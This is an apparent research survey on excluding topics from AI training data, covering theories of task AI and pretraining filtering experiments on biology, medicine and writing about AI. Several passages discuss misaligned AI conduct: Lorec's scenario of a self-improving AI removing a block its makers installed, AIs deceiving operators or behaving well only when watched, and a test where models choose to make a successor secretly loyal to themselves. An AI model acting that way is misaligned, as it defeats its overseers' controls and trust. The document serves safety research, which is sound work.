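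Modelling the other agents is a common remedy, but it may not be the only one. *Position* (2024), a paper about theory-of-mind tests for language models, notes that agents often learn to predict what others will do because their own best action depends on it, but that a policy does not necessarily require such a prediction. For example, the policy "match the rival's last price" responds to a rival without predicting anything about it. The workshop paper cites findings that agents that reason explicitly about others coordinate better, which shows that such reasoning is useful but not that it is indispensable. Neither world-model theorem settles whether it is indispensable, because neither covers an environment in which several agents learn at once.

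The more recent *World Models in Pieces* (2026) links knowledge to tasks more finely. Because a general agent does not perform equally well at everything, the paper gives a separate guarantee for each transition. An agent that does well at goals built around a particular transition must represent that transition accurately. An AI might therefore need to know a great deal about how metal cracks but hardly anything about how people haggle.

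How much competence an AI loses without models of other minds depends on its tasks. Nobody's beliefs affect whether an alloy cracks. Passengers' wishes affect how full a bus is, but a timetable planner may need only last year's passenger counts, at least until the fares change. In a negotiation, almost every result depends on what the other side wants and expects, and the other side adjusts as it goes.

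### Dennett's argument from compression

A record of behaviour might in principle replace an understanding of minds, but still be far too large to use. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people predict one another by a shortcut. They assume that a person has the beliefs and desires that make sense in that person's position, and expect the person to act sensibly on them. Richens and Everitt cite Dennett's book *The Intentional Stance* when they define an agent.

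In one of Daniel Dennett's examples, a woman answers the telephone, learns that her husband is bringing his boss home for dinner within the hour, and asks him to pick up some wine. Anyone who hears her can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle inside. A visitor from Mars who knew physics perfectly, but had no concept of belief or desire, would have to calculate the movements of an enormous number of particles to make the same prediction. Dennett thought the visitor would also miss a real pattern, because the husband would probably still arrive with the wine if he took another road or went to another shop.

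An AI can store much less information if it predicts people's actions from their goals and beliefs. Suppose that it predicts which way drivers will turn in a town with 1,000 junctions and 100 common destinations. A table of turns needs 100,000 entries, one for each combination of junction and destination. If the AI assumes that drivers want to reach their destinations and know the roads, it needs only a map and each driver's destination. When a road closes, much of the table is wrong, but the AI with the map can predict the new routes of drivers who know about the closure.

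A delivery AI already has a map and a method for planning its own routes. It can predict another driver's route by running that method from the driver's position. Much of its ability to model other minds would then be its own planning ability, applied to someone else. The builders could not remove its planning ability without making it worse at deliveries, so they would have to stop it from using that ability to predict others.

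But the shortcut works badly for people who are lost, drunk or acting from habit. It works for a thermostat but is pointless, since the wiring is just as easy to describe as a "desire" for warmth. A count of passing cars may predict the traffic on a bridge better than guesses about individual drivers. Even if a compact description of human behaviour is essential, it need not be the one people use. A trained network might predict what drivers do from a summary that contains nothing like a belief, although a designer who wanted to exclude models of minds would then struggle to recognise what to exclude.

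### Designs that do without human models

Several designs accept the loss of competence and reserve the AI for work that barely involves people. Yudkowsky's behaviorist genie could predict minds only with an approved set of crude models. This restriction is severe, but he hoped the genie could still achieve important things because it would be very good with physical objects and technology.

Kumar and Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), called for more work on AI that does not model human preferences or thinking. One of their reasons is that human approval is better evidence of good work when the AI knows nothing about people. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and its reviewers like the plan. If the AI knows nothing about people, the plan probably looks good because it is good. If the AI has a detailed model of its reviewers, it may have found a plan that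 merely appeals to them. Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that software bugs would be more dangerous in an AI that understands people. A bug that reversed its goals could make it pursue what people most want to avoid, and an AI that set out to deceive its operators would know which errors they tend to make.

Kumar and Garrabrant write that it is not obvious how to put such an AI to good use. Somebody has to specify each task exactly, without relying on the AI to know what people want, and written specifications usually leave out things that people care about. For example, a transit planner that had never learned about passengers might meet every stated target for cost and speed with routes that require four changes of bus.

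Information about people is also difficult to keep out of the tasks. A transit system is for human passengers, so its specification describes them to some extent. Even an abstract puzzle reveals something about the person who designed it. And some human abilities may be worth copying into an AI but impossible to separate from information about what humans want. Kumar and Garrabrant do not estimate how much competence an AI would lose by avoiding such information, but they suggest that developers should decide early whether an AI will model people, and then either do it very well or not at all. That is in some tension with Yudkowsky's idea that a partial exclusion can be good enough.

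STEM AI is a design along the same lines. Its developers would train it only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would inspect its internal workings to check that it was not thinking about anything else. Such an AI could not manage a company or teach a class, but it could still be extremely valuable if it helped to cure major diseases. It also could not help to align the next generation of AI, because it would be safe only as long as it did not think about humans or their relation to AI. The exclusion would therefore remove an ability that safety researchers particularly want, while the AI would still accelerate other technology.

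Specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, already do some of this work without modelling people. It is less clear how to build a general scientific reasoner this way, because today's language models acquire much of their general ability from text that people wrote for other people. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training AI in computer-generated virtual worlds, where it is less likely to develop models of humans. But such an AI would have to discover for itself many ways of reasoning that a language model can learn from books. That could be the largest part of the competence cost, and it would affect the AI's ability to do physics as well as its dealings with people.

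Excluding models of people could make an AI easier to oversee, because developers who inspect its internal workings may find it simpler to detect whether it is thinking about people at all than to tell whether its thoughts about them are honest or manipulative. But oversight also teaches an AI about people. If human reviewers correct its reasoning as well as its final answers, it learns what they like. This could be the main source of knowledge about people for an AI that does physics, though it would add very little to what an AI needs to know to sell insurance. Without feedback on its reasoning, an AI may develop ways of reasoning that are harder for anyone to check.

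The protection may also weaken as the AI becomes more capable. An AI that pursues goals in the physical world has a reason to acquire resources, and people control most of them. A very capable physics AI could start learning about people to get those resources, and it could learn quickly. STEM AI therefore looks more promising for systems somewhat beyond human ability than for systems far beyond it.

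### Would a reflective AI remove the block?

An AI that can examine its own workings might come to object to an exclusion. The argument that it would remove the block comes from a pseudonymous writer, Lorec, who posted *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* on the forum LessWrong in September 2024. In full, it goes as follows:

1. Developers build a task AI for one limited job, such as making two strawberries that are identical down to their cells. They give it goals that leave humanity unharmed, and they block it from thinking about distant superintelligences.
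2. The AI improves itself until it is slightly more intelligent than its makers, who did not design its new workings in detail and cannot foresee its thoughts.
3. It reads Vernor Vinge's story *True Names*, in which human hackers hunt an opponent called the Mailman. His replies arrive so late that he might be sending them from beyond the Earth.
4. The AI sees a resemblance to its own position. People can largely take one another's humanity on trust because they are the same kind of creature. The AI is a different kind, so it has to check for itself that its makers are who they seem to be.
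5. While checking, it finds the block and suspects that an alien mind, rather than its makers, may have installed it.
6. To rule out an impostor, it removes the block.

After that, the AI alone determines how its defences against such minds develop. Lorec concludes that the developers would do better to make those defences robust from the start.

The last step is the weakest, because removing the block would not tell the AI who installed it. If its makers installed it, removing it exposes the AI to the danger they feared. If an alien mind did, the AI begins to think in detail about an opponent that has already beaten it once. A cautious AI might prefer to stop and ask its operators, as a task AI should. That would not satisfy an AI that suspected its operators, but such an AI would have reason to doubt every instruction it received, and removing one block would not remove that doubt.

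The third step depends on what the AI reads. Lorec considers withholding science fiction but objects that an AI sheltered in this way would be a poor test of alignment methods meant for wider use. This objection is a reason to prefer a different experiment, but it does not show that the exclusion would fail.

Yudkowsky's view that some level of exclusion is good enough helps with the fifth step, because the developers could then explain the gap in the AI's thinking. They could tell it in general terms that distant minds may exist, that reasoning about them in detail is dangerous, and that a block therefore prevents it. The AI would then not find the block strange. But it would also have the idea of a distant mind from the beginning, which is all it needs to wonder whether the explanation is genuine.

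A task AI's limited running time is a clearer argument for the exclusion. Lorec calls such blocks "metastable", a physics term for a state that lasts until something disturbs it enough. An AI with open-ended goals would have unlimited time to meet such a disturbance, but a task AI stops when it has made its strawberries, so its block may need to last only for weeks.

Another objection is that the block is unnecessary. Commenting on Arbital's entry, Christiano said he was not concerned about the danger of a simulated hostile mind. He argued that it would matter only if speculating about aliens were a far better way to develop a powerful AI than ordinary research, which he thought could happen only if AI progress on Earth were extremely slow. He also feared that researchers who raised such strange concerns on weak grounds would lose credibility when they raised better-supported ones. Yudkowsky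 agreed that he would not lead with the subject with sceptics, but he still took the danger seriously.

If Christiano is right, Lorec's AI is in little danger with or without the block. But his comment does not fully answer Lorec, because it is about a hostile mind that the AI simulates, while Lorec fears one that influences the AI from a distance through the AI's own reasoning.

Christiano also argues that a powerful AI must in any case judge its own robustness correctly, and this applies to both dangers. An AI with such judgement might well keep the block. If it knew that it could not yet think safely about hostile superintelligences, it would have the same reason as its makers to avoid the subject. But the block would then last because the AI agreed with it. Lorec is therefore probably right that a block cannot replace sound judgement in an AI able to rewrite itself, though it could still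 protect the AI while that judgement develops.

The same reasoning is less favourable to excluding models of other minds in general. An AI that makes strawberries may never run into a block on modelling distant superintelligences, but it would run into a block on modelling people whenever a supplier sent an ambiguous email or an operator gave an unclear order. Removing that block would help with the task, so the AI would have a reason to want it gone even if it never suspected an alien mind existed.

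## Pretraining experiments that removed biology, weapons and medical knowledge

An agent that works among people probably needs some model of them, but researchers cannot work out from theory how much other ability a language model loses when its builders withhold a topic. To measure the loss, they train two models from scratch in the same way, except that one never sees the documents on that topic. They then compare the two models' scores on everything else.

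Several groups have published such comparisons since August 2025. They wanted models that could not help anyone build a weapon, so they removed text on dangerous biology, on weapons, or on medicine as a harmless stand-in. None of them removed game theory or psychology. Their results are still relevant to the competence cost of excluding a domain, because the groups also tested the retain domain, the subjects they wanted to keep. Most separately tested the adjacent domain, the kept subjects closest to the removed ones (the forget domain).

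### Removing text about biological threats

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens (words and fragments of words). They wanted the models to lack the kind of facts covered in WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. Experts wrote its questions on subjects close to biological weapons, such as the genetics of dangerous viruses, but kept the questions harmless.

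To find the relevant text, the researchers used a language model to compile a list of 6,178 technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase that used more specialised text. A weak filter did the same in the main phase. In the final phase, it passed the flagged documents to a classifier, a smaller network that assessed whether a document was really about the topic, and removed 4.96% of that phase's documents.

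The word list found 98% of the relevant documents in a labelled set, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. In another run, O'Brien and colleagues removed flagged documents only if the classifier scored them as more likely relevant than not, which took out 0.94% of the documents in the main phase. The strong filter removed about nine times as many, and much of the difference was presumably ordinary science.

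Every model trained on the same amount of text. The table gives the percentage of questions each one answered correctly.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all four answers shown | 42.97 | 35.37 | 33.99 |
| WMDP-Bio, each answer scored separately | 36.34 | 24.44 | 26.77 |
| MMLU (57 school, college and professional subjects) | 44.92 | 43.21 | 44.82 |
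| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.44 | 75.73 | 76.88 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.08 | 47.29 | 54.05 |
| HellaSwag (what happens next in everyday scenes) | 55.75 | 55.90 | 55.78 |

The researchers dropped questions from WMDP-Bio that a model could answer by test-taking tricks, such as always choosing the longest answer, which scores 46% on the original test. Scoring each answer separately makes such tricks even harder because the model cannot compare the options. With this scoring, the strong filter reduced the model's accuracy to chance (25%).

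With the strong filter, the average over the four general tests fell only from 56.05% to 55.53%, and O'Brien and colleagues concluded that filtering caused no apparent net loss outside biology. But the individual scores are noisier than the average. The weak filter raised the LAMBADA score by seven points, though knowing less about viruses is very unlikely to help a model predict the last word of a passage. The gain may come from the documents that replaced the removed ones, or from chance differences between training runs. For the same reasons, the strong filter's 1.7-point drop on MMLU may or may not reflect a real loss of ability.

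The filtered models' ignorance was fairly durable. It withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related papers, whereas safeguards added to a finished model usually fail within a few hundred steps. That is still a modest barrier to someone determined to restore the knowledge. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such run costs about $50 in computing for someone who already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues also trained the filtered models further on Wikipedia text, and the missing knowledge did not return. This result is more relevant to the builders of a task AI, who are not trying to restore the knowledge, because it means they could probably keep teaching the model other things without accidentally undoing the exclusion.

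O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper, and put the summary in the prompt along with the question. The filtered models answered well. They had lost the facts but could still understand and use a text about them, even in the domain that had been filtered out. This is good news about the competence cost, but it also means that filtering stops excluding knowledge once the AI can look it up, so developers who want to maintain the exclusion also have to restrict what the AI reads.

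### How strict to make the filter

Removing more text from the training data should make a model more ignorant but also less useful. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off at the AI company Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Their classifier scored every document for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They removed the documents that scored above a threshold, trained a model on the rest, and repeated this with different thresholds.

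They reported results as a relative score, which counts only the part of a model's accuracy that guessing cannot explain:

relative score = (accuracy with filtering − chance) / (accuracy without filtering − chance)

At the filtering threshold Chen and colleagues preferred, accuracy on weapons-related questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The questions had four options, so chance was 25%. Filtering therefore reduced accuracy above chance from 8.7 to 5.8 percentage points, which is the 33% reduction they reported.

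The raw drop was only 2.9 points, and each accuracy had a margin of error of 0.4 points. If both accuracies were off by that much in opposite directions, the true reduction could be as small as 25% or as large as 41%. The unfiltered model also knew little about the subject, so it is uncertain how much knowledge the same filter would remove from a model that knew a great deal.

The relative score also makes O'Brien and colleagues' results look a little less harmless. Their strong filter lowered MMLU from 44.92% to 43.21%, a relative score of 0.91. If the drop was real, the model lost about 9% of its above-chance performance, even though only four of the test's 57 subjects are close to the removed topic.

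At their preferred filtering threshold, Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in the harmless abilities they tested, which were prose, code, mathematics, MMLU as a whole, and MMLU's chemistry and biology questions. When they filtered too aggressively, scores on the chemistry and biology questions fell most, as one would expect if the classifier had begun to discard ordinary science.

Mathematics scores, by contrast, fell at some filtering thresholds and rose at others. This looks like noise, because if the weapons documents had been teaching the model mathematics, the loss should have grown steadily as more of them were removed. The result is reassuring about excluding weapons knowledge, but it provides little evidence about excluding game theory or decision theory. Mathematics would be the adjacent domain for those topics, and this experiment measured it too imprecisely to detect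 a moderate loss.

Recognising the text to remove was difficult. The group's most accurate classifier on artificial test documents was a large language model given written instructions. When they used it to double-check what a smaller classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly *higher* on weapons questions than one trained without any filter. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones. Weapons text at least has a distinctive vocabulary, but a novel in which one character bluffs another teaches something about strategy without using technical terms.

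### Removing medicine but keeping biology

Medicine and biology overlap heavily, so separating them is a harder test of precision. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this separation in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, trained on educational web pages. They classified human physiology, virology and neurology as medicine, but not psychology, public health or pregnancy. Which losses count as collateral depends partly on how the designer classifies such topics.

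Rathi and Radford found the usual method of removing whole documents wasteful. Their classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. The documents it left in also had medical passages scattered through them, and only 23% of all documents contained no medical tokens.

They therefore also filtered individual tokens, in two ways. One keeps a medical word in the text as context but doesn't train the model to predict it. The other replaces the word with a blank marker, so the word never reaches the model.

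To compare the methods they used loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and converted it into computing power. They asked how much compute an unfiltered model would have needed to predict medical text equally badly:

slowdown = compute spent on the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss

For the largest model, document filtering caused a slowdown of about 30-fold, and replacing medical tokens with blanks caused one of more than 7,000-fold. This means the model trained with blanks predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute. In this series, compute grows roughly with the square of a model's size, because larger models also train on more text. On medical text, a model of 1.8 billion weights therefore performs like an unfiltered model with about 330 million weights if the slowdown is 30-fold,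 and like one with only about 22 million if it is 7,000-fold.

These ratios are so large partly because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If each tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 10%, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a loss about 50% higher, and a 30-fold slowdown would mean a loss about 17% higher. Token filtering was much more thorough than document filtering, but not by the factor of 233 that separates their slowdowns.

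Both methods brought the largest models close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered their scores in biology, and neither method had a noticeable effect on other sciences or the humanities.

Rathi and Radford trained models of 521 million weights while filtering 3% to 50% of all tokens. The more they filtered, the worse the models became at predicting both biology and medical papers. For the same loss in medicine, token filtering harmed biology less than document filtering did. The widest filters lowered performance in all areas. Rathi and Radford expect that larger models could make up much of this general loss, because they learn more from the text that remains.

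*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) repeated the comparison with models of about a billion weights, but tested how well they answered questions instead of how well they predicted papers. The table gives the increase in loss on the correct answers relative to an unfiltered model, so a higher number means more lost knowledge.

| Method | Medicine | Biology | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
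| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

With either kind of filtering, the damage to biology was about a third of the damage to medicine. Token filtering removed more than twice as much medical knowledge as the other method, but also more than twice as much biology, a less favourable result for token filtering than Rathi and Radford's. The damage to general subjects was tiny in both cases, so scores on those subjects alone would not have shown the loss in biology.

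The last row shows Glarou and Jaggi's own method. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the filtered text, they added one step that trained the model to predict the removed medical documents worse. Compared with token filtering, this did more damage to medicine but only a little more than half as much to biology. Collateral loss therefore depends on the removal method as well as on how closely two subjects overlap.

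The models that had not learned medicine still answered questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained some of theirs to chat and asked them common health questions. One listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes of botulism, a form of food poisoning. Another distinguished a cold from Covid by its temperature in degrees. These were small models, but the failure suggests that test scores understate the loss of competence. An AI may fail to detect the limits of its knowledge, and may make related errors in tasks that only touch on the missing topic.

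Builders can reduce that risk by teaching the AI to decline. After Rathi and Radford gave the models examples of refusals, the one trained with blanks refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. Its internal activity still differed between medical text and other text, perhaps because unfamiliar words stood out. But models trained with token filtering were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. An AI with a similar gap might learn to avoid a whole topic but fail to follow a rule that allows one part of it, such as novels about aliens, and prohibits another, such as detailed models of alien minds.

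### Confining a topic to one part of the network

Filtering fails when the classifier misses a document, because the model then learns from it. Another approach confines what the network learns about the topic to a part that its builders can delete. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) developed a version called selective gradient masking.

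After each prediction in ordinary training, the training program calculates how a small change to every weight would have reduced the error. These values together form the gradient, and the program adjusts all the weights accordingly. Selective gradient masking cancels some of the adjustments, depending on what the text is about. To remove biology, it works as follows:

1. The builders reserve a small part of every layer of the network for biology.
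2. When the text is about biology, the whole network makes the prediction, but the program adjusts only the reserved part.
3. When the text is clearly about something else, the program switches the reserved part off and adjusts the rest, which learns to manage without it.
4. When nobody is sure what the text is about, training proceeds as usual.
5. At the end, the builders set the reserved weights to zero.

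The method tolerates missing labels because, in the fourth step, unlabelled biology text mostly changes the reserved part too, once that part has started to specialise in biology. Shilov and colleagues tested this on a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After deletion, the model's ability in Spanish was about that of an ordinary model trained on fewer than a million tokens of it.

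They then trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7% of the text. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another without the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. All the models trained for the same number of steps.

The model with the deleted part had the least knowledge of biology, but it was slightly worse than an unfiltered model at general subjects such as history and geography, a difference equivalent to losing 5% or 6% of its training compute. Both filtered models were slightly better than the unfiltered one at these subjects, because the training steps saved on biology went to other topics.

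The models ranked differently on the adjacent subjects of medicine, chemistry and earth science. Removing only the biology articles made a model worse at these subjects than an unfiltered one, and removing the adjacent articles as well made it worse still. The model with the deleted part scored between these two filtered models, although it knew less biology than either. A designer who cares about the adjacent subjects might therefore accept the compute penalty. Shilov and colleagues' models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous knowledge, so all these comparisons are based on how well the models predicted text.

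*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to four topics at once: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The network had 800 million weights and a small separate module for each topic, which the researchers could switch on or off after training. They reported the results as a compute ratio, the reciprocal of the slowdown. A ratio of 1 means a model does as well as an unfiltered one, and 0.5 means it does as well as an unfiltered one trained with half the compute.

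With accurate labels, the modules and plain filtering gave similar results, and filtering kept general ability at 0.99. The two methods gave different results when Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training text. Plain filtering then hardly removed the target topics, leaving a ratio of 0.85 on them, while the modules brought the ratio down to 0.60. Designers would probably face the same problem with game theory, since much of the text that teaches it is unlabelled history, business news and fiction.

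Builders can also use modules to exclude a topic from one copy of an AI and keep it in another. For instance, a version with the module for that topic could design auctions while a version without it ran a laboratory. Some of the loss of competence would then affect only jobs that can be done well enough without that knowledge.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied a related technique to much larger models that had already finished pretraining. These models contain many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Jin and colleagues added new experts, trained the model so that hazardous knowledge moved into them, and then deleted them. In a version of Qwen3.5 with 35 billion weights, accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell by 48.4 points, while the MMLU score changed by less than three. The original model knew the subject well,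 scoring 83.2% on WMDP-Bio, so this experiment avoids the weakness of removing knowledge that a model barely had.

### Whether the price rises with size

The available evidence suggests that removing a topic does not do more harm to a model's other abilities as the model grows, even if larger models connect subjects more richly. Roland and colleagues trained models of 50 million to 5 billion weights without text on cybersecurity, nuclear physics or Lisp. As the models grew, they fell further behind unfiltered models on the removed topics but stayed close to them on general text and on virology, which the filter had left in.

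Roland and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A small model improves on any subject mainly by learning how language works in general, which it can do from the text left after filtering. A larger model has already learned this, so more of its improvement comes from learning facts specific to each subject. Filtering removes those facts only for the targeted subject.

Maiwald and colleagues found a similar pattern outside language. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion weights on the amino acid sequences of proteins, leaving out proteins from viruses. At every size, the filtered models predicted missing amino acids in non-viral proteins as well as unfiltered models did. When predicting the effects of mutations, filtered models improved with size only 36% as much as unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins, so the viral data contributed little to performance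 outside its own domain.

The models trained from scratch in these experiments are all small by current standards. The largest, with 6.9 billion weights, answered fewer than half of the MMLU questions correctly. Such a model cannot plan a vaccination campaign or run a company, with or without the removed knowledge, so the tests could not show whether a gap in one subject would make a model fail at a long task that draws on many. Jin and colleagues' larger models are better evidence, but MMLU tests one question at a time.

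### How far the results reach

These studies compare models trained on equal amounts of text. O'Brien and colleagues replaced the documents they removed, in part with flagged documents that the classifier had cleared. Chen and colleagues drew their filtered collection from a larger pool to keep it the same size. This is a sound way to isolate the effect of a missing topic, but it doesn't measure the effect of training on less text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri (2026) examined filters that remove low-quality text and found that large models can learn something useful even from very poor material. When good text is scarce and compute is plentiful, discarding text may significantly weaken a model.

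Replacing 8% of a training collection is easy when more text is available. Removing text about other minds would mean discarding novels, letters, news and most conversation, with little left to replace them. The closest of these experiments to that situation is Rathi and Radford's widest filter, which removed half of all tokens and lowered performance everywhere.

An average score can also hide a severe loss in one subject. If the 57 subjects in MMLU counted equally, a model that fell from 45% to pure guessing in one of them would lose only about 0.35 points overall. O'Brien and colleagues' tests could easily have missed such a loss. Detecting it would require scoring the affected subject separately, as Glarou and Jaggi did with biology. When the excluded knowledge is about game theory or other minds, nobody knows in advance which subjects to check.

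These experiments differ most from Yudkowsky's proposal in removing subjects, such as virology and medicine, that consist mostly of facts. A model cannot work out from texts on law or cookery which mutations help a particular virus to spread. O'Brien and colleagues think this is why their filter succeeded where attempts to filter out toxic language have often disappointed. They suggest that precise facts come from a small share of documents, whereas general behavioural tendencies do not depend on any particular document. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering also seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

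Strategic reasoning is an ability, not a fact or a tendency, but like a tendency it has no particular source. A model could learn to anticipate an opponent from chess commentary, detective stories or reports of wage negotiations. If so, removing game theory textbooks would have little effect on either the ability or the model's general competence. A filter wide enough to remove the ability would probably also remove much ordinary competence. Roland and colleagues accept that when a removed ability overlaps substantially with a wanted one, no method may be able to separate them cleanly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the filtering of such intertwined abilities as an open question, with attacking and defending computers as its example.

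The evidence applies best to filtering out text about distant superintelligences. Few documents discuss them, and those that do use unusual terms that a word list could catch, so a filter should remove most of that text with little harm to anything else. Academic decision theory is almost as easy to identify. AI is a larger topic with a distinctive vocabulary, and Chen and colleagues already suggest filtering out papers on how AI systems might deceive their overseers.

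Knowledge of other minds is at the opposite extreme. Rathi and Radford found some trace of medicine, a specialised subject, in 77% of the documents they examined. An even larger share probably mentions what somebody wants, believes or intends, and removing those words would leave very little to read in many of those documents.

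## A pretraining experiment that removed writing about AI

Researchers have come closest to directly testing the original proposals by removing writing about AI itself. The reason for excluding this topic is that an AI that knows how people train, test and monitor AI systems can more easily behave well only while someone is watching.

### Millidge's proposal

In 2023 the AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed removing documents from training data if they could teach a model about its own internal workings, or about how people align AI systems and catch misaligned ones (those with aims their makers did not intend). A crude version would drop all machine-learning papers on arXiv and everything on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the discussion of alignment happens. Millidge guessed that this would remove about 80% of the relevant material. He thought developers should err on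 the side of removing too much, because some documents would get past any filter.

He expected large safety gains with almost no loss of general capability. An AI that knew nothing would be safe but useless, so the loss must become serious at some point, but he thought the first steps away from current training data would reduce capability very little.

One objection is that many plans for aligning advanced AI rely on AI systems to do part of the research, and a model trained without any alignment research would be a poor assistant. Millidge's answer was to train without that material, test the model for safety, and only then fine-tune it on alignment research under close supervision. Developers would still withhold the exact tests they use to catch misbehaviour. This plan depends on fine-tuning to restore the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' biology models still lacked most of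 the missing knowledge after 305 million tokens of training on the subject, so turning a filtered model into a good research assistant might take much more than brief fine-tuning.

Removing text about AI might also weaken a model's general reasoning. Training on computer code seems to improve that reasoning, and training on machine-learning papers might too. Millidge would have been surprised if the forums had this effect, since they are tiny compared with a training dataset, but he was less confident about the papers. If the loss was too great, he suggested, developers might replace the removed text with machine-written text about alignment that was plausible but subtly wrong. Training on that text would teach the model falsehoods about AI.

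He gave little weight to the complaint that developers are running out of good text and can't spare any. They already discard pornographic and copyrighted material for legal reasons, and he expected the alignment material to be a very small share of the total. He accepted that a superintelligent AI might infer enough of what was missing to defeat the filter. But he thought it very unlikely that filtering would make no difference, and he thought it was worth trying because the downside was so small. That argument depends on his estimate of the downside, which he had no experiment to support.

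### Training a model without the AI discourse

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion weights with and without most of the usual writing about AI. They did this to test whether training a model on a lot of writing about badly behaved AI makes it behave badly too, not to hide information from it.

Tice and colleagues filtered documents using a list of words and phrases. Some terms removed a document at a single mention, including "HAL 9000" (the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*), the names of AI companies and safety organisations, and technical terms such as "large language models". Words for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", removed a document only if it also contained a negative word such as "kills" or "manipulates". The list flagged 9.30% of the documents in the main phase of training and 7.88% in midtraining, a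 shorter final phase with higher-quality text. The researchers replaced the flagged documents by repeating ones that had passed the filter.

They built the list to miss as little as possible. It flagged all 230 documents about hostile AI and similar beings in a set they had labelled by hand, but it also flagged a lot of harmless text on science, software, ecology and military affairs. One flagged document was a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a course on professional networking but included a guest's remark that humans would be in endless genocidal conflict with any equally intelligent species.

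A filter this wide removes far more text than the small share Millidge had in mind. It probably also removed most text about distant superintelligences, since its list included "superintelligence" and the name of Yudkowsky's institute. The experiment is therefore relevant to Millidge's original, narrow exclusion as well as to the wider topic of AI.

Both models then went through the same post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The table shows the share of questions each model got right on each test.

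| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| PopQA (recalling facts) | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| CUTE (letters and spelling within words) | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.49 | 0.48 |

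Half of the total drop comes from CUTE, and writing about AI seems unlikely to help a model with spelling. Another model in the study was trained on all the usual text about AI, plus extra stories about AI systems behaving badly, and scored only 0.26 on CUTE. Filtered models trained on extra text about *well-behaved* AI scored 0.30 to 0.32. The drop therefore looks more like chance variation between training runs than an effect of the missing topic. Each model cost about $35,000 to train, so Tice and colleagues trained only one per condition and could not measure that variation.

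The results on general capability therefore fit Millidge's guess well. But the filtered model still knew something about AI, because the filter left basic knowledge of the subject in place and post-training used more than two million example conversations, many of them between people and AI assistants. Repeating other documents also kept the amount of training text constant, so the scores do not include any loss from training on less text.

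None of the seven tests required a model to reason about AI. MMLU includes machine learning, but only as one of 57 subjects, so a loss there would barely change the average. A reader of Millidge's proposal suggested a benchmark for how much a model knows about alignment, and Millidge agreed that it would be valuable. That benchmark would have been more informative here than another test of school science. As in the biology experiments, the models were also too small for long tasks, including those where knowledge of AI matters most, such as diagnosing a failed training run or supervising other AI systems.

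The result applies poorly to excluding game theory or knowledge of other minds. A word list can find most writing about AI, but discarding a tenth of the documents would not remove most writing about what people want and expect.

### What the exclusion achieved

To measure behaviour, Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 questions in which an AI must choose between two actions. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. Before post-training, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time on the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, and the filtered model chose it 31% of the time.

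A third model was trained on all the usual text about AI, plus machine-written documents in which AI systems face such choices and act well. These documents made up about 1% of its training text, and it chose the misaligned action 9% of the time. They covered the same scenarios as the questions, which could have made the test easy. On 1,503 other questions, drawn from a textbook and not used to write any of the documents, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 40% of the time, the filtered model 22%, and the third model 6%.

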